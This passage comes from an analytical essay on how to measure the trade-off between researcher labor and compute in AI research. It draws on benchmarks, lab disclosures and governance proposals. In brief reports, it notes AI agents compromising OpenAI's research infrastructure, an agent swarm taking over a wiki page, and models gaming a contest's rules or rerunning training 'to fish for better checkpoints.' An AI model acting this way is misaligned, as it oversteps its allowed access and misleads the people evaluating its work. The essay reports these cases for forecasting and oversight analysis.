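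This is enough to create a false trend. Suppose researchers publish 100 ideas at the start of every year. From each year's batch, labs adopt 20 ideas a year for the first three years and never use the other 40. At the end of 2026, an analyst calculates the average lag for the ideas adopted so far.

| Year of publication | Adopted by the end of 2026 | Average lag of adopted ideas | Adopted within one year |
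|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 60 | 18 months | 20% |
| 2025 | 40 | 12 months | 20% |
| 2026 | 20 | 6 months | 20% |

The average lag falls by two-thirds although nothing has changed. The last column avoids the error by comparing ideas at the same age.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, makes better use of the data. It keeps the ideas that nobody has adopted yet and counts each of them for as long as someone has been watching it. The standard estimate of the share still unadopted after t years is

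$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

where n_i is the number of ideas that were still unadopted at the start of their i-th year and that the analyst could follow through that year, and d_i is the number adopted during it. In the example, labs adopted 60 of 300 ideas in their first year, 40 of 160 in their second and 20 of 60 in their third. The share still unadopted is therefore 0.8 after one year, 0.6 after two and 0.4 after three, which is correct. If labs were really getting faster, the curve for recent ideas would fall more steeply than the curve for older ones.

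The calculation needs a list of ideas that someone drew up without knowing which would succeed. Barnett worked backward from finished models, so his catalog contains only successes. In *Who is leading in AI?*, Cottier, Besiroglu and Owen (2023) came closer by taking innovations from a survey of language models and checking whether each of the ten largest documented models used them. This also showed where labs had not adopted an idea. But an idea was more likely to be in the survey if some lab had already used it.

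Without such a list, an analyst can still compare how quickly ideas were adopted by counting only adoptions within a fixed period after each idea appeared. In the example, half of the adoptions within two years came in the first year, for ideas from both 2024 and 2025. If adoption were really getting faster, that fraction would be higher for the 2025 ideas. The comparison has to exclude ideas from 2026, which haven't had two years yet, and the share of ideas that labs never adopt remains unknown.

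### What a lab could publish

A lab could solve most of these problems with its internal records. For every idea that reached a first experiment, including those it later rejected, the lab could record the dates of the first small result, the first test larger than a fixed fraction of its largest run, the decision to include the idea in a main run, and the release. Without revealing the ideas, it would only need to publish the median time in each stage and the share of ideas that reached a main run within 6 and 12 months, updated quarterly.

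The most useful interval to measure is from the first small result to the decision to include the idea, because the release schedule doesn't affect it. The lab should report how much of that interval went to writing and debugging code, waiting for chips, and running tests, and how much compute the tests used. If waiting times fell because the lab had bought more chips, compute per idea would stay the same. If labor was replacing large tests, compute per idea should fall too, and more ideas should go into a main training run without their own large test.

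Rejected ideas should be counted separately from ideas the lab stopped tracking. Suppose a lab rejects 60 of 100 ideas in the first month and later adopts 20 of the remaining 40. Then 20 percent of the ideas reached a main run, but a survival curve that treats the rejected ideas as if the lab had stopped tracking them would give 50 percent. An increase in early rejections could therefore look like faster adoption. The increase would be evidence of substitution only if the lab was still finding the good ideas.

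## Could the substitution be measured directly by experiment?

All five signs come from labs that chose their own mix of labor and compute, for reasons outsiders can only guess at. In an experiment, the experimenter sets the mix, so a lab's investors or release schedule can't explain the result. Ho and Whitfill argued in 2025 that further study of existing data would add little and that experiments were the best way forward. They suggested, for example, giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much each could innovate.

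Cunningham and colleagues propose three ways to measure the substitution, each cheaper than the one before. A lab could give teams random amounts of both research labor and experimental compute. It could do the same with AI agents supplying the labor. Or it could ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice as much of both. The results would affect their forecast of AI progress. They calculate that progress would keep accelerating by itself if each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive, and they estimate the recent figure at about 9 percent. If σ is low, that figure would fall quickly once experimental compute became scarce.

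### What three answers would show

If the manager's answers are A for twice the researchers, B for twice the compute and C for both, then under the CES formula A × B is less than C when σ is below 1, equal to C when σ is 1, and greater than C when σ is above 1. When σ is below 1, doubling one input helps more if the other is plentiful, so doubling both has a larger effect than the two separate effects multiplied together. These results hold for any weights on labor and compute, and also if research has diminishing returns to scale, because diminishing returns lower C along with A and B.

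The third question, about doubling both researchers and chips, can determine whether the estimates imply a ceiling on progress. The reader who guessed that Anthropic's output would rise 1.5-fold with twice the researchers and 1.18-fold with twice the chips didn't say what doubling both would do. If it would double output, σ is about 0.46 and progress has a low ceiling. If it would multiply output by only 1.77, the product of the two guesses, σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling.

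But managers would have to answer very precisely. With equal weights and constant returns, the correct value of A is 1.38 if σ is 0.71, 1.41 if σ is 1, and 1.46 if σ is 2. A manager who rounds to the nearest tenth would say 1.4 in the first two cases. The product A × B is only slightly more informative, at about 1.9, 2 and 2.1 in the three cases. If each manager's guess for A were typically off by 20 percent, and the weights were known, it would take more than 500 managers to tell a σ of 0.71 from a σ of 1. The industry may not have that many people who could answer well, and averaging their answers wouldn't remove an error they all share.

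It would be better to ask managers about a tenfold increase in researchers. Five managers would then be enough, assuming the same typical error. But few managers have seen a team grow tenfold while its compute stayed the same, so their answers would depend more on their theories about research than on experience.

### How much labor an experiment would need to add

Real teams vary much more than managers' guesses, because one lucky idea can be worth a year of ordinary work. The number of teams needed in each of two groups, one with extra labor and one without, is roughly

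$$n = 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

where s is the standard deviation of the logarithm of progress among similar teams and d is the logarithm of the ratio between the two predictions. The constants give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent level. The table assumes that chance often makes a team twice as productive as the average, or half as productive, so that s is ln 2.

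| Labor | Pace if σ = 0.71 | Pace if σ = 1 | Pace if σ = 2 | Teams per group to tell 0.71 from 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.46 | about 13,000 |
| 10× | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.3 | about 110 |
| 100× | 3.9 | 10 | 30 | 9 |

An experiment that only doubled labor would have no realistic chance of measuring the substitution, but one that increased labor a hundredfold would need only a few teams. A lab could achieve that increase by running 100 times as many agents, though it could not hire that many researchers.

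Even a hundredfold increase in labor isn't enough to measure σ if the experiment changes nothing else. Progress would be 3.9 times as fast if σ is 0.71 and labor and compute have equal weights, but also if σ is 1 and labor's weight is 0.3. To tell these apart, the lab could give a third group ten times the compute and the original amount of labor. That group's progress would be 2.4 times as fast if σ is 0.71 and 5.1 times as fast if σ is 1.

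Chips for a small experiment would be affordable. OpenRSI, a research community building large tests for AI research agents, lists a planned pretraining task with models of up to about 2.5 billion parameters that takes 18,432 H100-hours per run. At the rental prices in Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, renting chips for two groups of nine teams would cost between $500,000 and $1 million. Renting them for an experiment that doubled labor and had 13,000 teams in each group would cost more than $700 million.

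The cost rises again if the experiments have to be near the frontier. If each of the 18 teams ran ten experiments, and each experiment cost 1 percent as much as GPT-4.5's final training, the total would be between about $230 million and $2.2 billion. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that only a few organizations could afford tests at frontier scale. A cheap experiment could therefore establish σ for small-scale research, but it would not settle whether small-scale research is enough.

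### Using agents as the extra labor

Experiments that take AI away from some participants have become hard to run. METR began one in August 2025 to measure how much AI speeds up software developers. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more and more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who rely on AI most were probably the most likely to refuse, which would make the measured speedup too low. METR also couldn't measure working time reliably when a developer ran several agents at once.

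A newer design gives everyone AI and randomizes which model they get. In the pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8x speedup. The pilot shows that experimenters can randomly vary the quality of AI labor without losing participants. If METR also randomized the number of chips, it could check whether the better model helps less when chips are scarce, as it should if σ is below 1.

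Varying the quantity of AI labor raises a different problem, because 100 copies of an agent may not do 100 times the work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that can reach only the lower apples on a tree. If λ is the share of possible improvements that agents are able to find, then

$$\text{share not yet found} = \lambda e^{-r_H x_H - r_A x_A} + (1-\lambda)e^{-r_H x_H}$$

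where x_H and x_A are spending on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which each finds improvements. Agents make fast progress at first and then stop at 1 − λ, however many of them a lab runs. As of March 2026, the paper estimates, an agent could contribute about as much to a well-optimized algorithm as a professional could in a week, but running it twice would not yield two weeks' worth.

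Experimenters could easily mistake this limit for a shortage of compute. Suppose agents can find 30 percent of all improvements, and one unit of agent labor finds about a tenth of those. Ten units find 6.6 times as many as one unit, but 100 units find only 1.6 times as many as ten. The apple-picking model doesn't include compute, but this 1.6-fold gain matches the gain in progress from the same increase in labor when σ is 0.71.

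Without a test that adds compute, a plateau in the agents' results is not evidence of a low σ, because the agents may have run out of reachable ideas. If the team with 100 times the labor also got ten times the compute, its progress would rise about sixfold with a σ of 0.71, but would not rise at all if the agents had run out of such ideas.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most detailed figures on what people and agents spend to get the same improvement come from the contest that produced the Muon optimizer. Every entry must reach the same level of error on eight H100 chips. To compare people with agents on this problem, METR (2026) introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve equal gains and below which the agent would achieve more.

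METR first estimated what people's improvements cost. Two leading contestants said that six of their records, worth a combined 9.8 percent improvement, took them about 140 hours. METR combined this with an AI model's estimates for the other records and settled on 16 hours per 1 percent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then let six AI models continue from a record set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, including the cost of 32 chips.

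Two of the models found nothing that survived retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, finding improvements of about 1.5 percent, which gave it an expenditure horizon of $3,300. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found improvements of about 1 percent and had a horizon of $2,300. The horizons depend heavily on the cost of human work. If people could achieve a 1 percent gain for $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $120; at $10,000, it would be $14,400.

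The breakdown of spending is more relevant to σ than the horizon is. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most agent runs. The two contestants each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, 25 in total. At 24 hours of work per record, chips made up 6 to 8 percent of their costs. One of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." For one record, a contestant studied the model's behavior for about 20 hours to find a hypothesis, then needed only three to five hours of tuning on a single chip.

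The contrast doesn't give a reliable estimate of σ, because the agents didn't minimize costs. If they had, and if their labor were 100 times cheaper than people's, a rise in compute's share of spending from 7 to 80 percent would imply a very low σ of about 0.14. But METR had given the agents continuous access to the chips and thinks they used the chips inefficiently. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly small adjustments to the same few settings. The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs." The agents were using runs in place of thought, which is the opposite of the substitution that would remove a compute bottleneck.

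A training run in the contest takes less than a minute and a half and costs around 50 cents, so people can afford to test every idea they have. A team whose every test costs a million dollars faces a different choice, and we can't infer from the contestants' or the agents' costs how much money careful thought could save that team.

Newer models may also do better. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR tested none of the models released just before the study came out, such as Fable 5. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that in a similar image-recognition contest, Fable cut the record time by 7.6 percent with a new technique, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 couldn't beat the record. Fable also exploited loopholes in the rules, so people had to regrade its work.

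METR could use the NanoGPT speedrun to measure σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, by varying how much chip time agents get and how much they reason per experiment. METR already has a constrained version, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, which it used to evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 in September (METR, 2026).

### Measuring thought in chip-hours

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) comes closer to measuring how thinking can replace experimental runs. On its eight open-ended research problems, the model being tested designs experiments and draws conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same for every model, runs the experiments. Work stops after 40 H100-hours or 120 hours of elapsed time. The benchmark measures how much compute the model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on the same problem.

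Opus 5.5 did best, with a compute multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could match the experts with about 43 percent of their compute. Among leading models, the multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The models' final scores have not sped up in this way and double about every 15 months. This may be because experts gain little from the last part of their compute budget, so a slightly higher score can greatly reduce the compute a model needs to match them.

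This is good evidence that better thinking reduces the number of experiments needed. It doesn't measure σ, because Sherburn compares researchers of different quality, and σ describes what happens when a lab adds more of the same labor. A model that designs better experiments makes every chip more productive, which is biased technical change.

The benchmark could measure σ if Sherburn kept the model the same, varied how much reasoning it did between experiments, and measured how far compute could fall without lowering the score. With equal weights at the start, the CES formula gives the following values for that drop.

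| Labor | Compute needed, σ = 0.5 | Compute needed, σ = 0.71 | Compute needed, σ = 1 | Compute needed, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 67% | 58% | 50% | 34% |
| 10× | 53% | 31% | 10% | none |
| 100× | 50% | 22% | 1% | none |
| Unlimited | 50% | 18% | almost none | none |

Even a tenfold increase separates the cases well here. If the model still needed a fifth of the original compute with a hundred times the reasoning, σ would be well below 1, at least for problems of this size. The apple-picking caveat also applies, since a model can run out of useful thoughts. Repeating the test with models of different ability would show whether the minimum compute depends on the problem or on the model.

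### Epoch's test of invention

A model can substitute ideas for experiments only if it can find good ideas, and the best recent evidence on whether models can do this is mostly negative. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch test in which GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had to invent a new technique for post-training, the stage after pretraining. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Human researchers had published SDPO too recently for either model to know about it.

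Sol achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Its method also slowed training, and Epoch put the figure at 15 percent after adjusting for that and for changes that fell outside the task. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its own repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Such repetition can make a useless method look good, because the best of ten identical runs scores on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean.

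The result counts against the expectation that today's agents can replace experiments with insight. They had plenty of time to think, and they still spent part of their compute on uninformative runs. But σ isn't necessarily low, because more compute might not have helped them either. Epoch could check by giving some other copies 300 GPU-hours and others 30,000. If all the copies did equally badly, the limit would be the quality of the labor, and the test wouldn't measure how better labor trades off against compute.

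Some evidence supports that explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still failed to match it, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only difficulty. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars of compute. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions.

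### OpenAI's restrictions as a natural experiment

Economists often look for natural experiments, in which an outside event changes one input for reasons unrelated to how productive it is. OpenAI's security restrictions in the summer of 2026 look like a candidate. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and then restored it with tight limits. Compute for reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI imposed the additional restrictions on Astra on August 7.

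In August, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent, but most of those chips went to other models, so total compute in the workloads OpenAI analyzed fell by only about 2 percent.

The substitution OpenAI describes is between two uses of compute. σ describes how well labor can make up for missing compute, and almost no compute was missing. A lab that already has the chips will give them to the next-best project whether σ is 0.5 or 2, since leaving them idle saves little money. The elasticity between Astra experiments and other experiments is also unknown, because OpenAI hasn't said how much harder the restrictions made working with Astra.

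The August episode would have been more useful if the freed chips had gone to customers instead of other research, leaving the Astra teams with 41 percent of their former compute. Even then, ordinary variation between teams would have hidden the effect of σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute. With labor unchanged and equal weights on the two inputs, the teams' pace would have fallen to 61 percent of its previous level if σ is 0.71, 64 percent if σ is 1, and 67 percent if σ is 2. With a 99 percent cut in compute, the predictions would be further apart, at 4, 10 and 30 percent.

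July is more promising because total compute for reinforcement learning did fall. But the labor available for research fell too, since teams had to spend time reworking their experiments for the new environment. Most of the Astra compute used between July 20 and August 6 went to testing the new safeguards, so the chart of Astra's allocation overstates how much ordinary research continued.

OpenAI may still have the records for a useful analysis. For each team and week, it would need the compute used for research experiments, the hours people worked and the tokens their agents used, excluding time spent on the safeguards. It could then compare restricted teams with unrestricted ones before and after July 20. Since OpenAI already sorts agents' tokens by type of work, it could check whether the restricted teams did more planning and analysis when they had fewer chips. It would also have to track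 how many of each team's ideas were later used in a main training run, because more planning alone might only mean that people were keeping busy.

### Running the same experiment twice

All of these designs measure σ at one moment. If the teams have just received their extra labor, that moment is too early on the adaptive account, because they would still be using methods developed when they had less labor. Experimenters could address this by leaving the teams with the new mix of labor and compute and measuring σ again later. If σ stayed the same, that would support the fixed-parameter account, and if it rose, that would support the adaptive one.

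An experiment could easily detect a change in σ if it increased labor enough. If σ were 0.5 at first and 0.83 after teams had adapted, 100 times the labor would initially double the pace of research and later multiply it by six. Detecting that change would require about seven teams per group. Doubling labor would multiply the pace by 1.33 at first and by 1.40 after teams had adapted, so the experiment would need more than 3,000 teams per group.

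A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, however, because AI models improve within months and any team gets better with practice. A fairer test would start a second set of teams at the later date, with the same models, labor and compute as the first. The new teams would also need the results of all the first teams' experiments, which are valuable in themselves, but not the first teams' working methods. If the experienced teams then did better on new problems, the most likely explanation would be that they had found better ways to use abundant labor.

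This comparison is cleaner with agents than with human researchers, because people can't unlearn a year's experience. A lab can restart an agent with the same model and instructions it had on the first day, and run it beside a copy that has the tools and procedures its team developed over the following months.

The measurement schedule should follow from the theory being tested. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might adapt within days or weeks, so the first measurements would have to come almost immediately, with later ones at three months and one year. Supporters of the adaptive account would also have to say in advance how much σ should rise by each date.

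Managers of AI research teams could answer a rough version of the same question in a survey now. They would estimate how much faster their teams would go with ten times as many researchers, both in the first month and after two years. Their answers would be opinions, but a large gap between the two estimates would at least show that they expect research methods to change.

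## Which measurements could arrive in time to inform forecasts?

A measurement of σ helps a forecaster only if it arrives before the values it distinguishes lead to different outcomes. The time available depends on what the forecaster wants to predict. The table shows how much labor it takes to reach a given pace of progress when compute is fixed and both inputs start with equal weight.

| Pace of progress | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
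|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | never | 5× labor | 4.5× labor | 4× labor |
| 5× | never | 1,700× | 55× | 25× |
| 10× | never | never | 810× | 100× |
| 20× | never | never | 110,000× | 400× |

A forecast of when progress will double in speed hardly depends on σ unless σ is close to 0.5 or lower, but forecasts of larger speedups do depend on it. If effective research labor doubled every four months, a σ of 0.83 instead of 1 would delay a tenfold speedup by about a year and a twentyfold speedup by more than two and a half years.

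In the Forethought note, Davidson similarly finds that σ values between 0.83 and 1 don't give significantly different paces until labor has grown about 100,000-fold. But the formula already gives a threefold difference when labor has grown 1,000-fold, with a pace of 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1. At 100,000-fold, the paces are 20 and 316. In either case, anyone who waits to infer σ from the pace will learn it late.

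Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent. He defines it as a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) within a year, without more hardware. If algorithms normally improve threefold a year, this is more than ten years of progress in one, and such a gain is impossible if σ is below about 0.77. Knowing whether σ is near the manufacturing estimates or near 1 would therefore help this forecast most.

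Some safety rules also depend on the pace of progress. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's most serious threshold for self-improvement requires a fivefold acceleration lasting several months, by which time AI would have advanced by about three years' worth of progress. Anthropic used a twofold threshold. With fixed compute, a lab would need four to five times the labor to cross the twofold threshold, for any σ from 0.71 to 1. To cross the fivefold threshold, it would need 25 times the labor if σ is 1, but 1,700 times if σ is 0.71.

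### What each new model adds to research

Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that doesn't require waiting for a large speedup. In their model, progress keeps accelerating by itself if

$$\frac{g_A}{g_R} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

Here g_A is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling each year, so the ratio is 1. The last term, which they estimate at 6.5, is how many points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many benchmarks, when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The middle term, the proportional gain in research effort from one more point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

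Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly benefit engineers. If Anthropic's researchers now get four times as much done, as they reported in the company's survey, their output has grown by about 9 percent per point, compounded.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. It also measures only people's output. With Greenblatt's weights, total research effort would rise only 1.7- to 2.1-fold, and the gain per point would be only 3 to 5 percent.

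The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite Anson Ho's estimate that algorithmic efficiency across all stages of training grows tenfold a year. That estimate lowers the threshold to 7 percent, which is below 9. If agents have instead raised the growth of research effort to tenfold a year while algorithms still improve threefold, the threshold is 32 percent. The gap between 15 and 9 is therefore weak evidence that self-sustaining acceleration hasn't begun.

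σ determines whether a lab that meets the threshold would keep meeting it. Suppose each new point on the index adds 32 percent to effective research labor, which is just enough to raise research effort by 15 percent today if σ is 1 and the inputs have equal weight. With experimental compute fixed, the gain per point would change as follows.

| Effective labor | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.71 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 |
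|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 14% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 10× | 2% | 8% | 11% | 15% |
| 100× | 0.2% | 4% | 8% | 15% |

These gains distinguish between the values of σ sooner than the pace does. With ten times the labor, the pace is only 14 percent higher if σ is 1 than if it is 0.83, but the gain per point is about a third higher. A forecaster would still have to tell a gain of 15 percent from one of 11 percent, and current surveys are far less precise than that. Technical workers whom METR surveyed estimated their productivity gain at between 1.4-fold and twofold, while Anthropic's researchers estimated theirs at fourfold.

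### How much data a shift in σ would take

Testing whether research methods are adapting requires at least two estimates of σ, one from before the change and one from after. Suppose σ rises from 0.7 to 1. If each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, their difference has a standard error of 0.14, and the rise of 0.3 is just over twice that. A study this precise would detect the rise only 56 percent of the time. For the conventional 80 percent chance of detection, each standard error would have to be about 0.076.

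Whitfill and Wu's estimate for raw compute has a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 when they allow for the guesswork in their data. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of information, so reaching 0.1 would take 12 to 43 times as much information as they had, and reaching 0.076 would take 20 to 75 times as much. Even 12 times as much would be more than 300 firm-years like theirs for each of the two periods, or almost 80 years of data from four labs.

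Dividing the existing data into two periods would make the estimates much worse. The standard error of σ is roughly

$$\frac{s}{d\sqrt{n}}$$

where n is the number of observations, d is the spread of the relative price of labor and compute (the standard deviation of its logarithm), and s is the variation in compute per researcher that prices don't explain. If the price follows a steady trend, cutting the period in half halves both n and d. The standard error then rises from 0.34 to almost 1.

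Collecting the same figures more often wouldn't help much, because a lab's staff and prices usually change little from month to month. Twelve monthly observations may be only slightly more informative than one annual observation. A large price change would be far more informative, and agents may be causing one.

Suppose a lab has 20 research teams and records each team's experimental compute and effective labor before and after agents' work becomes ten times cheaper relative to compute. If chance often doubles or halves a team's ratio of compute to labor, comparing the two sets of records gives a standard error of about 0.1. These 20 teams would be as informative as 300 firm-years of the old data. If the lab measured the same teams again a year later, it could also check whether their response to the lower price had grown.

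However, all the teams in one lab depend on the same supply of chips. If a delivery increased every team's experimental compute by 30 percent in the same month, the estimate of σ would be 0.11 too low, and adding more teams wouldn't correct it. Records from several labs would help, because the labs would receive chips at different times.

### How old the figures would be

Whitfill and Wu's data end in 2024, and their paper came out in August 2025. OpenAI published its figures on agent use in September 2026, about three weeks after the last of the data was collected. This difference in delay matters a great deal if research is changing quickly.

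Suppose again that effective research labor doubles every four months. An annual average published eight months after the year ends describes conditions from 14 months earlier, on average, and labor has grown 11-fold since then. A monthly figure published three weeks after the month ends describes conditions from about five weeks earlier, and labor has grown by less than a quarter. Some inputs have grown even faster. The total running time of OpenAI's agents was below human working time until June and 3.1 times human working time by mid-August, so it doubled at least once every seven weeks or so.

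Monthly figures would still miss Davidson's adjustment period of "days or weeks." A lab would need weekly or daily records to observe it, and it probably has them for compute. Chan and colleagues expect frontier companies to track compute meticulously to manage costs and plan infrastructure. The table gives rough estimates of how soon a lab could know each result and lists what would delay it for everyone else.

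| Measurement | Soonest a lab could know | Main delay for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for agents and for experiments | Days | Secrecy |
| Sizes of experiments | Days | Secrecy |
| Managers' estimates | Days | Finding managers who will answer |
| Accuracy of performance predictors | Weeks, after larger runs confirm or refute them | Secrecy |
| Compute per unit of effective labor | About a month | Quarterly or annual accounts, and no agreed way to count agents' work |
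| Share of ideas in use after 12 months | A year | Labs may never publish the ideas |

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their proposed metrics are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already happened. By the time these metrics show a worrying trend, it may be too late for some responses. They add that automating the last task that only people can do could greatly speed up progress while barely changing the metrics.

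*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on a July 2025 workshop with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. Its possible trailing indicators include how companies divide their research spending, whom they employ and which tasks they give to AI. Employment may be especially slow to respond, because AI could sideline researchers before employers change whom they hire or dismiss.

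Toner and colleagues consider benchmarks potential leading indicators, because AI systems must be able to do a task before companies can use them for it. But most benchmarks test only whether AI can do research tasks, and a lab whose agents pass every such test could have a σ of 0.5 or 2. A benchmark provides early evidence about σ only if testers also vary how much compute the agents get, as they could with TasteVal.

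Even timely data might not settle the dispute. The workshop's participants mostly expected either rapid progress or an early plateau, and both groups could explain away contrary evidence. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, for example, one group could blame a basic limit on the models' intelligence and the other poor software tools. Someone who expects σ to rise could guard against this by predicting, for instance, that experimental compute's share of research spending will stop growing within six months of a large fall in the cost of agents.

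### What labs are willing to reveal

Chan and colleagues rate how feasible each of their metrics would be for companies to collect and how sensitive the results would be.

| Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of compute use | Moderate to high | High |
| Compute share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
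| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Staff surveys on AI use | High | Low |

The distribution of compute use is the most informative metric for estimating σ, but also the most sensitive, because it would show competitors how much compute a company has and how productively it does research. Chan and colleagues note that many frontier companies stopped disclosing even their pretraining compute in 2024. Staff surveys are easy to publish but provide little information about σ unless they include questions about what would happen with more labor or compute.

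Chan and colleagues suggest industry-wide totals, which would protect individual companies, but a total could change without any company changing its methods. For example, if a lab that uses many agents grew faster than its competitors, agents' share of the industry's compute would rise.

Toner and colleagues marked which of the workshop's indicators seemed especially valuable or especially easy to collect. Researchers' impressions and measurements of the pace of progress received both marks, but the division of research spending, which matters most for σ, received neither. These choices make sense for finding out whether AI is speeding up research, but a forecaster who also wants to know how long the speedup can last needs the spending data.

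Anthropic and OpenAI have published more than any law seems to require about how they use AI in research, but they choose which figures to release. Toner and colleagues describe voluntary disclosure as patchy. They say companies have little incentive to collect some of the data, may want to keep it from competitors, and might release whatever supports a story that attracts investors. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might instead understate automation because they fear government intervention. Outsiders can't correct for bias in the figures without knowing which motive is stronger.

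Openness about research also doesn't guarantee openness about other matters. Fortune (2026) reported that, shortly before OpenAI published its account of research acceleration, evidence emerged that a swarm of its agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company had failed to disclose the incident. By contrast, OpenAI repeated its flattering figure of 3.1 agent-workdays in an essay about how AI makes more work worthwhile for businesses.

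Choosing which figures to publish after seeing them can make trends appear where none exist. OpenAI's record for experiments per active experimenter comes from a 20-month series. If a series like this had no trend, its latest month would have a 1 in 20 chance of being the record. A company that tracked 20 unrelated, trendless series of the same length would have a 64 percent chance of at least one new record. OpenAI's increase is probably real, since its compute and agent use both grew a lot, but a company could remove the doubt by committing in advance to publish a fixed list of figures.

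### When definitions change

OpenAI says that its figures don't cover all use of agents and that its methods are preliminary. It counts everyone in its research organization as a "researcher," including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Even a small change in this definition can distort an estimate of σ. Suppose a lab with 1,000 researchers starts counting 250 infrastructure engineers as researchers too. Its measured compute per researcher falls by 20 percent. If labor became 40 percent more expensive relative to compute in the same year, the new definition alone would lower the estimate of σ by 0.66.

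Counts of agents' work are even easier to change by accident. The 3.1 agent-workdays include the running time of subagents, which other agents launch, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. If an update made each agent launch extra subagents to repeat the same work, the figure would rise without any more research getting done.

A forecaster who takes figures from press coverage could mistake a difference in wording for a trend. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and an article in The Decoder whose headline said "over 90%" appear to describe the same Anthropic report.

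### What the law requires

Existing rules mostly require companies to describe how they manage risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) makes large developers explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. The European Union's AI Act requires some disclosure of training compute. Toner and colleagues conclude that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reveal little about how far companies have automated AI research. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with both, documents its procedures for managing risks. A company could fully meet such requirements without revealing how much compute it uses for experiments.

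OpenAI supports going further, and wrote in September 2026 that it and other companies should have to publicly track their progress toward recursive self-improvement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how a federal law might do this. Developers would publish reports on how they track that progress and share "appropriate" measurements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body. Independent assessors would check the measurements periodically. But companies could redact trade secrets from the public reports, probably including how they divide their compute. The federal law would also override state laws on the same risks, so states couldn't use those laws to demand the missing figures.

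The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the plan leaves out earlier steps that its most important requirements, including comparable transparency reports, depend on. For estimating σ, one such step would be a common definition of experimental compute, so that all labs treat the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning the same way. OpenAI has since called for shared measures of progress toward self-improvement and described several federal safety proposals as serious, but none of those proposals has become law.

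Mandatory reporting could also have drawbacks. Some workshop participants with government experience said frontier companies were already willing to share information informally. Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal duties might give company lawyers more control over what gets shared and write into law a list of indicators that soon becomes outdated. They suggest that officials could also use informal requests and invited testimony, and that companies could give detailed data to the government and a more general account to the public.

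Someone has to check what companies report. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* compares disclosure without auditing to a stock market where Walmart could report any income it liked. The critique of OpenAI's threshold objects that self-improvement was the only risk category in the GPT-5.5 system card that no outside evaluator had assessed. Auditors could check the split of compute against a lab's records of which jobs ran on its chips, but it would be harder to check how much human work an agent had replaced.

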